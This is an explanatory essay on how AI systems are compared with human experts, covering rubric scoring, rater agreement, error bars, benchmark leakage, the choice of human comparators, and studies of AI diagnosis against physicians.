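Researchers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, to score work that has no yes-or-no answer to check, such as a treatment plan or a legal memo. For example, a rubric for advice about a headache after a fall might give 7 points for mentioning the warning signs of bleeding and 5 for asking about blood thinners, and subtract 6 for recommending aspirin. An answer that mentions the warning signs and recommends aspirin earns 1 of the 12 available points, or 8%. Whoever writes the rubric decides how much each error counts by setting its points.

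HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, works this way. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 AI-written summaries that Google shows above search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content that an answer should avoid.

Raters can also compare two pieces of work directly. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled work by AI models and human experts on 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Removing the labels may not have hidden who did the work, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes named itself. A rater who recognises an AI's style may judge the work by that AI's reputation.

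With several raters, researchers can check whether a result depends on one person's taste. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) had two blinded raters score each consultation in 58 simulated cases and averaged their ratings. It then repeated the main analysis, leaving out one rater at a time.

### What agreement statistics show

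Raw agreement between raters can look impressive when most of it is due to chance. Suppose two raters each call 90% of answers acceptable, choosing at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 88% of answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, with average kappas between 0.56 and 0.66. Clear written criteria may improve agreement. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two AI models graded the severity of 171 omissions from clinical notes and agreed 66% of the time, but kappa was only 0.18.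 A different pair of models using a severity rubric reached a kappa of 0.66.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every rating is the same. On one item in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, raters agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.027. Chance agreement was so high that a few disagreements brought the observed agreement down almost to the chance level. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports the same problem when physicians compared two simulators, and also gives Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by very uneven ratings. It is safest to report raw agreement alongside kappa.

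Agreement also depends on what raters judge. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found a reliability of 0.915, close to the maximum of 1, for the total score on case-specific rubrics. Reliability was poor for more subjective items, such as whether the doctor explained things clearly.

Physicians often disagree even when they use the same rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in ratings. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest came from the particular case or from unexplained variation.

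Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had about two and a half times the odds of disagreement between raters, but real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. So writing fuller cases might reduce disagreement more than replacing strict raters would. Agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, because they can all make the same mistake.

### How certain is a difference?

The clinic's 1,000 people are a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. For a share *p* of *n* independent cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.2 percentage points for the physician's accuracy of 81%. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 78.6% to 83.4%.

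The sensitivity estimates are less certain because only 100 people are sick. The physician's 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so the AI's 92% could easily be higher by luck. The difference in specificity, 88% against 80% on 900 healthy people, is very unlikely to be due to luck.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing answers case by case when both sides face the same cases. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. If the correlation between the physician's and the AI's scores is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy from 1.6 points to 1.1, about as much as doubling the number of cases would. For yes-or-no scores, McNemar's test uses only the cases that one side got right and the other got wrong. If the AI was right in 15 of 20 such cases, a split at least that uneven would happen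 about 4% of the time between equally good decision-makers.

These calculations are wrong when cases are related. One reading test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a recent study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

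Comparing many systems creates more chances for a lucky result. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired approach to any number of models.

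The people in a comparison are a sample too. If individual physicians' accuracy typically varies by 5 percentage points around the profession's average, a study with four physicians, like the Greek one, would estimate that average with a standard error of at least 5/√4 = 2.5 points, however many patients it included. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) addressed this by giving 25 cases to each of 32 clinicians and estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new random samples of both clinicians and patients from the data. A study that resamples only patients can show at most that the AI beat those particular clinicians.

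Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance should not determine which option to choose. If one bus route has averaged 30 minutes and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster route even if the difference could be due to chance. This is right when somebody has to choose now and switching has no downside. A hospital deciding whether to replace a working procedure can often collect more data first, and the standard error helps it judge whether that is worthwhile.

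### Rare but severe errors

A good average score can include a few disastrous decisions. With a 9.1% threshold, the AI costs the clinic 92 units less than the physician, but one more error costing 100 units would erase that advantage. If such an error happens once in 1,000 cases on average, a test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. A test of that size with no such errors can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

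Researchers can count severe errors separately instead of averaging them with minor ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) did this for medical advice and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI model. Most were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, and a rubric that only deducted points for bad advice would not have counted them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer.

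### Test questions that leak into training

A language model may score well because the test questions and answers were in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways they can get there, including through copies of the test files, blog posts about the questions, paraphrases and translations. Error bars don't reveal the problem, because a memorised answer is correct every time.

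*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of leaked test questions in four publicly available base models (models before their final stages of training). After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out the next questions in the test and their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is severe, since the model could probably have answered some of the leaked questions anyway.

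The same researchers tested finished models on slightly modified coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the modified ones. The model may have learned the originals too closely, although some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder. In a different test, the model had to write a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, its list included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden marking code.

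No existing method detects leakage consistently, according to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Published medical cases are a risk in comparisons with physicians, because the model may have been trained on the case report, while the physicians are seeing the case for the first time. New cases from a hospital's private records are much safer, and so are questions about events that have not happened yet.

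## Which people should an AI system be compared with?

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in 75% of a set of yes-or-no cases. Experts in the same field average 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The AI beats the average expert and, if the experts' abilities follow a bell curve, about 73% of individual experts. But a hospital that employs ten such experts can expect the best of them to be right about 82% of the time. If three average experts judge each case independently and the majority decides, they will be right about 78% of the time:

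0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. So the AI beats the typical expert but loses to both the best of ten and the panel of three. Whether it is "better than experts" depends on the human comparator, meaning the people whose decisions researchers compare with the AI's and the conditions they work under.

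### Novices, typical practitioners and the best performer

Some tests compare AI systems with novices. *ARC-AGI-3* consists of unfamiliar games, and according to *VISTA* (2026), the benchmark's organizers recruited 486 members of the public and gave each game to ten people who had never seen it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. This is a sensible baseline for learning a new game, but it represents only successful novices because it excludes everyone who gave up or ran out of time.

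Other studies compare AI systems with the people who normally do the work. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with the kind of doctors who usually supervise nurses in Kenyan public clinics. Of the 51 doctors, 27 had less than a year's experience. Raters scored the doctors' written advice at 2.86 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, compared with 4.25 to 4.72 for the models. This comparison is useful to a nurse who would otherwise ask one of these doctors, but it provides little evidence about how the models compare with a senior specialist.

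The best performer is harder to identify. Suppose we give each of the ten experts 50 questions and pick the top scorer. Luck typically moves an expert's score on 50 questions up or down by about 6 points. The top score will average about 86%, but the person who achieved it will get only about 80% right on new questions. This is slightly below the 82% expected from the truly best expert, because the test sometimes picks the wrong person. Even if all ten experts had the same ability, 70%, the top score would be about 80%. Researchers who want to compare an AI with the best expert should therefore use one set of questions to choose the expert and another to make the comparison.

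### Individuals and groups

The panel of three reaches 78% only if its members make different mistakes. If a quarter of the cases mislead every expert, and each expert is right about 93% of the time on the rest, each still averages 70%. But the majority reaches only 74%, and the AI beats the panel. Three physicians who trained at the same hospital may be closer to this second example.

Whether an AI system outperforms a group of people can depend on how the people's results are combined. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 hard questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since far surpassed, solved 22% of the questions. The average team solved 19%, but the eight teams between them solved 35%.

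Epoch AI considered 35% too generous, because that score gave people eight attempts at each question and the AI only one. It considered 19% too low, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. A score that counts any team's success is also achievable in practice only if somebody can recognize the right answer among the eight. The same applies to a score based on the best human attempt at each task, which *TasteVal* (2026) uses in a test of research skill.

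### The "superhuman" scores of 2023

By 2023, AI systems had scored higher than people on several standard tests of language understanding, and some researchers were calling them superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores came from. They concentrated on SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks.

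On most of the tasks, the systems answered the whole test, while the people answered only a small part of it. On a task with yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, or 3% of the test, which gives it a standard error of about 3 points. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4%, so its lead could easily have been due to chance.

The people tested earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, though for some tasks nobody had reported the pay. The lowest rate was for a reading task on which the best AI system outscored people by 4.7 points. On two of the tasks that paid $23.75, people scored 100%. Low pay may have hurt scores on the reading task, since people earning $3.60 an hour have little reason to read a passage twice. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, so these results don't prove that better pay would have closed the gap.

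The human score was based on a majority vote in some tasks and on an average of individual scores in another. In the example above, this choice changes the result from 70% to 78%. Some official answers were also wrong. In a question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counted as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A system can learn such quirks from a dataset's training examples, which can give it an advantage over a person who sees the question for the first time.

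Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. Their advice is still useful, although the systems they examined are now obsolete. They recommended training and paying human participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers. Anyone can then calculate the average, the best score and the majority vote instead of relying on whichever the researchers chose.

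### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has a separate set of requirements for comparisons with people. The developer should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. It should give their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and disclose any differences between their test and the model's. It should also describe how much time they had and used, what resources they could consult, and what motivated them to do well.

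A developer with no human comparator should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. One acceptable reason is that earlier models already scored far above experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing the new model with a more capable one instead can have a ratchet effect, in which each model looks unremarkable beside the last even as the models become dangerous.

In most comparisons, unmotivated or badly equipped participants make an AI look more useful than it is, and in a weapons test they make it look more dangerous. The STREAM standard can't prevent either mistake because it covers what developers report rather than how well they run the test. A developer could choose a poor comparison group, describe it fully and still meet the standard.

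Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports against STREAM. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and it appeared somewhat better than them. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge that their comparison was uneven on a virology test, where the experts had to identify every correct option but the model had to pick only one.

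### When equal conditions are fair

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over the human side of the comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, though their experiments tested persuasion, which isn't the same as making good decisions. AI models and people argued for political policies in text conversations, and listeners weren't told which they were talking to. Listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with a conversation about something non-political. Every group except the random members of the public also competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

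| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |

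The AI models produced a shift of about 13 points. They beat random members of the public by 8.2 points but the debaters by only 4.6, so a study that had recruited only from the general public would have greatly overstated the AI's lead over skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, and the coaching made no statistically significant difference.

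The experiments also show how easily a person can appear better than the AI by luck. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, three were above the AI's average at the usual 5% significance level. But if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 estimates would have passed that test by chance.

The AI and the coached debaters tied in one condition, when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

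Which of these comparisons is fair depends on the question. The limit on length and speed helps explain why the AI wins. It reduced the checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12, which suggests that the AI's advantage comes mostly from the amount of information it supplies. But a charity raising money through online chats has no reason to slow its AI down and lose the advantage it would be paying for. In a later experiment without the limit, the AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

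Epoch AI equalized conditions differently, by choosing contest questions that suited the participants' backgrounds. No mathematician knows every field that the full test covers, and Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. The selection was fair for that purpose, but someone who just wants answers to mathematical questions would benefit from the AI's broader knowledge, so a comparison made for them should include that knowledge.

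Testing people and AI systems under equal conditions can also take away a human advantage. In the persuasion experiments, nobody could paste text into the chat, so the debaters couldn't use prepared paragraphs as a campaign worker might. The physicians in the Greek head-injury study saw the same spreadsheet as the AI, but at work they would have examined the patient. Letting physicians consult reference materials also changes the comparison. A good test of any restriction is whether it would apply when people and AI systems do the real job.

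### Cost per decision

Comparisons of accuracy usually leave out the cost of each answer. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared language models with Rwandan doctors and nurses at answering questions from community health workers. An answer cost $5.43 from a doctor, $3.80 from a nurse and about a third of a cent from a model. In the Kenyan study, an answer cost $3.35 from a doctor and about one cent from a model.

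Suppose that each expert in the opening example charges $4 per case. The panel of three then costs $12 and is 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI, which costs almost nothing. If all mistakes cost the same, the panel is worth paying for only when a mistake costs more than about $350 ($12 ÷ 0.034). The AI would therefore be the better choice for a decision about a cheap cream for a rash, despite being less accurate, while the panel would be better for suspected meningitis.

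Using the AI costs much more if a person has to check its answers. Rutunda and colleagues paid their expert raters $9.17 per assessment. They estimate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year. A fair comparison of costs should therefore include whatever supervision the AI will have in use.

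### Replacement, second opinion or filling a gap

A hospital that is considering replacing people with an AI system should compare the system with the staff who now make the decision, working with their usual tools and time. If the staff normally refer difficult cases to a specialist or discuss them in a meeting, the comparison should include that step. For example, if three physicians in a department review each scan, evidence that the system outperforms a typical physician working alone wouldn't justify replacing the department.

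When an AI gives a second opinion, a worker with its advice should be compared with the same worker alone, and also with the worker advised by a colleague if one is available. The AI's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much its advice can help. Suppose a physician is wrong in 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If an AI is wrong in only 25 cases, but all 25 are among those 30, it can correct no more than five of the physician's mistakes. A less accurate AI that made different mistakes could catch all 30, though it would also disagree in some cases where the physician was right.

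*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) tested a language model that commented on health workers' care plans in two Nigerian clinics. Physicians who had independently assessed the same patients then judged the care. This is better than reviewing the written record, which can't show what the health worker missed or left out.

Sometimes no expert is available. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 essay for the newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick proposed that in these cases the best available AI should be compared with the best human who could help at that time and place. Mollick pointed out that many people have no one who could help, though he didn't think the AI systems of the time could provide medical care well or safely.

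The Rwandan study's comparator was too strong for this question. Its doctors and nurses wrote the advice that a health worker might get from a telephone service, but the service was hypothetical. Without it, a health worker would have to decide alone or send the patient elsewhere, so an AI could do worse than the doctors and nurses and still improve care. It could also do harm, for example by reassuring a patient who would otherwise have travelled to a hospital. The comparison should therefore include what patients do when they get no advice.

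## Do AI systems make better clinical decisions than physicians?

AI systems now usually diagnose written cases more accurately than generalist physicians do, with the widest lead on rare and puzzling diseases. When patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to an AI system before an appointment, its diagnoses were about as good as the physicians'. Most of these comparisons measure the accuracy of the diagnosis rather than the quality of the decisions that follow, such as which test to order or which drug to give.

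### Diagnosis one step at a time

In most earlier tests, the AI read a complete summary of the case and then named the disease. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI told the Reuters reporter Lapid. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, starts with almost nothing and has to work out what to ask. Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had already explained how the test works, using 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine:

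1. The physician or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman had a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics had not helped.
2. The physician or system asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. The gatekeeper, a language model with access to the whole case file, releases only the findings requested. It turns down vague requests and does not interpret results.
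4. Each test adds its price, taken from a US health system's 2023 list, and each round of questions adds $300 for a visit.
5. The judge, another language model, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's care would be largely the same.

No case file covers every test someone might order. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when a result was missing, but this hinted that the test wouldn't help, so it now makes up a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers found eight possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. Physicians also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, usually because it had been too strict.

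MAI-DxO has one language model play five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, without MAI-DxO, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The table shows the overall results from 2025.

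| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best got 41% right. They saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems were tested on all 304. This difference probably did not favour the AI systems, because they tended to do better on the newest cases. The journal had published most of these after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the scores. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the physicians were not allowed to look anything up.

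The *Science* study let physicians use textbooks and the internet. On the journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and these physicians 36.1%, a 47-point lead for the AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The physicians scored about 16 percentage points higher than in the 2025 study, which suggests that looking things up helps, although the two studies may have differed in other ways. On 325 cases from a database of emergency visits, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%, a lead of about 34 points.

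The tests that MAI-DxO chose cost between half and two-thirds less than the physicians' tests. In 2025 the saving was only about a fifth, and only for the version with a budget. Both figures are estimates for simulated tests, so they don't show that a hospital would save as much.

Most of the AI's lead comes from the underlying language model rather than from the panel of five. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the journal cases right at about $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000. It helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

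The reference diagnoses for the emergency cases are uncertain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, some answers marked wrong were right, and a perfect diagnostician would score well below 100%. Such errors would affect both AI and physician scores, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

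The choice of physicians matters more, because specialists or whole teams usually handle cases like the journal's, and the study included neither. It compared the AI system with a generalist working alone, which is realistic for a remote clinic but not for a teaching hospital. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such systems should be measured against individual physicians or hospital teams.

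### Real emergency records

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and usually said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and from each physician included the right diagnosis or something very close.

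| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when the record contained little more than the main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the better physician with 42. By admission the counts were 62 and 60, and o1's two-patient lead was smaller than the seven-patient gap between the two physicians. Two physicians are too few to show how o1 compares with emergency physicians in general. The scores are also rough, since the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time.

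The study's most widely quoted result is about management, meaning what to do next for a patient. On five written cases, o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their normal resources. The physicians' answers came from an earlier study, which used different graders. The Substack writer allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring rewarded long lists. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items. Screening for food insecurity earned as many points as a CT scan of the abdomen, and there was no penalty for needless tests.

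This is a serious flaw in a measure of decision quality, because ordering every test would score well despite being a bad decision. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4, an older language model, scored only 42% on the same cases, so writing like a language model was not enough to score well.

On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, o1's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. According to allenlimd, this pattern is evidence that o1's advantage depends on the scoring. It could equally reflect the small number of cases, since a six-case test can easily fail to detect a real difference of 20 points.

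Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency comparison a proof of concept. Emergency physicians often have to decide who needs help first, who can go home and what to treat immediately, and they can do this well without knowing the exact disease. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study did not examine which patients o1 got wrong. If its mistakes were concentrated among older people or those who speak little English, the average result would not show it.

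### Consultations with actors and patients

Google's AMIE, a language model system for medical conversations, has to get the history from the patient. In three studies, actors played patients and held text chats with either AMIE or a primary care physician. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarizes the results:

- Tu and colleagues (2025) used 159 scenarios and 20 physicians. AMIE's first diagnosis was right 78% of the time and the physicians' 66%.
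- Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for 19 physicians.
- Liévin and colleagues (2026) followed 100 invented patients over several visits. Raters judged 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of those from 21 physicians.

Ferber and colleagues (2026) built a simulated emergency department from the hospital records of 574 patients. An AI agent using GPT-4o and o1-preview worked through the records and requested examinations on its own. On the 311 cases that ten physicians also attempted, the agent was right 87.8% of the time and the physicians 78.1%. The agent was also better at choosing procedures, requesting 53.5% of the relevant ones compared with the physicians' 38.3%.

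These physicians did far better than the ones in the MAI-DxO study, probably because all of Ferber's cases had one of eight diagnoses, which made them easier. The AI systems scored similarly on both sets of cases, but their lead over physicians was about 10 points here and 47 on the journal cases. A large lead on journal cases therefore mostly reflects how hard those cases are for a generalist.

Google and Beth Israel then tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). People with an upcoming urgent care appointment were asked to chat with AMIE first, while a physician watched. Ninety-eight people completed both, and the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Eight weeks later, a panel used each patient's chart to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE's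 first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its top seven suggestions included it in 90%.

Physicians rated diagnoses and plans without knowing whether they came from AMIE or the clinic's staff. Their ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the staff's plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

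The staff had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the full medical record, and see AMIE's summary, which included its suggested diagnoses. They reported reading the summary before the appointment in 44 of the 60 questionnaires they returned. AMIE's suggestions may also have influenced the reference standard used to measure its accuracy, because in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis and the standard was a clinician's opinion.

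A list of possible diseases can also affect the patient, but a diagnostic score that gives credit for including the right disease anywhere on the list doesn't measure this. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that one clinician judged a conversation somewhat harmful because AMIE had mentioned lymphoma, which might have frightened the patient.

### Harm and changing one's mind

*First, do NOHARM*, the study that counted potentially severe errors in medical advice, used 100 real cases that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. Its experts made 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, which works out at three ratings for each. Across 31 language models, up to 22.2% of cases involved potential for severe harm, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. (An earlier version gave a maximum of 24.6%.)

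The best models were still safer than generalist physicians, so the results don't show that physicians are safer than AI in general. Safety depends heavily on the choice of model. It was only moderately correlated with scores on other AI and medical knowledge tests, so a hospital can't rely on high test scores to identify a safe model.

The script concordance test measures whether someone changes their mind appropriately in response to new information. Suppose a physician suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient has had a fever for three days. The physician rates how much more or less likely the clot now is, on a scale from −2 to +2. The most popular answer on an expert panel usually earns full credit, and less popular answers earn partial credit. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

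McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 750 such questions from ten international collections. The models did considerably worse than they do on multiple-choice medical exams. This suggests they were better at recalling what a disease looks like than at judging how much weight to give one new fact. But the test scores answers by how well they agree with a panel of experts, so a model that weighed the fever correctly would lose points if most of the panel weighed it incorrectly.

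The MAI-DxO results reduce this concern somewhat, since the system had to revise its list of diseases after every finding and still usually reached the right one. But a system can overreact to several findings before reaching the right diagnosis, and in a hospital each overreaction might lead to an unnecessary test or drug.

### Which objections do the newer studies answer?

Critics of the early studies said that somebody had already done the hard part by turning a confusing visit into a clear summary. This objection largely fails for short visits, because o1 read unedited records in the Boston emergency study. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, acknowledges in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* that the model would probably have been less impressive with records from a month-long hospital stay. The objection is weaker still for the AMIE clinic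 study, where patients described their problems in their own words. MAI-DxO has to choose its own questions, but the gatekeeper answers them in precise clinical language that few patients would use.

In all three studies with actors, physicians had to diagnose people through text chat, which they rarely do, and this may have lowered their scores. In the Boston emergency study, physicians read the records instead, and o1 still did better at triage. At the clinic, where physicians saw patients in the usual way, AMIE had no lead. Part of AMIE's earlier advantage may therefore have come from the chat format, but the clinic's physicians also had AMIE's notes, so we can't tell from this study.

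The newer studies partly answer the objection that researchers chose rare diseases. The emergency cases and the clinic's patients are much closer to ordinary practice, and AI systems did well on both. But everyone in the journal cases was seriously ill, and everyone in MAI-DxO's emergency set was ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Neither set measures how often the system would send someone with a harmless cough for a biopsy. A system that always suspects serious disease has an advantage when every patient is seriously ill. The clinic study included minor complaints, but with 98 patients it could easily miss a rare and dangerous mistake.

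None of these studies resolves the objection about physical examination. When MAI-DxO queries the gatekeeper about a patient's heart, the reply describes what a physician heard through a stethoscope, so the system depends on that physician having listened carefully. Saab and colleagues included photographs and heart tracings, but these replace only a small part of an examination. The results therefore apply to AI systems that work from findings someone else has collected.

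They also don't show whether physicians make better decisions when they use such a system, which other researchers have tested on written cases, or whether patients end up healthier, which a trial in Kenya has examined. In Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel, consenting patients can use MAI-DxO alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

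## Do algorithms and language models decide better than judges?

In New York City, a statistical model ranked defendants by risk more accurately than the judges who decided whether to jail them before trial. But in a randomized trial of bail decisions, the judge made better decisions than either a risk score or a language model. Some language models follow legal rules far more consistently than federal judges in experiments with simulated cases, but it is disputed whether this makes them better at judging.

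### What would the people in jail have done?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant, set bail (money that the defendant must post to go free) or order detention. By law, the judge is supposed to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime, not decide whether the defendant is guilty. In New York, the judge is supposed to predict only whether the defendant will miss court.

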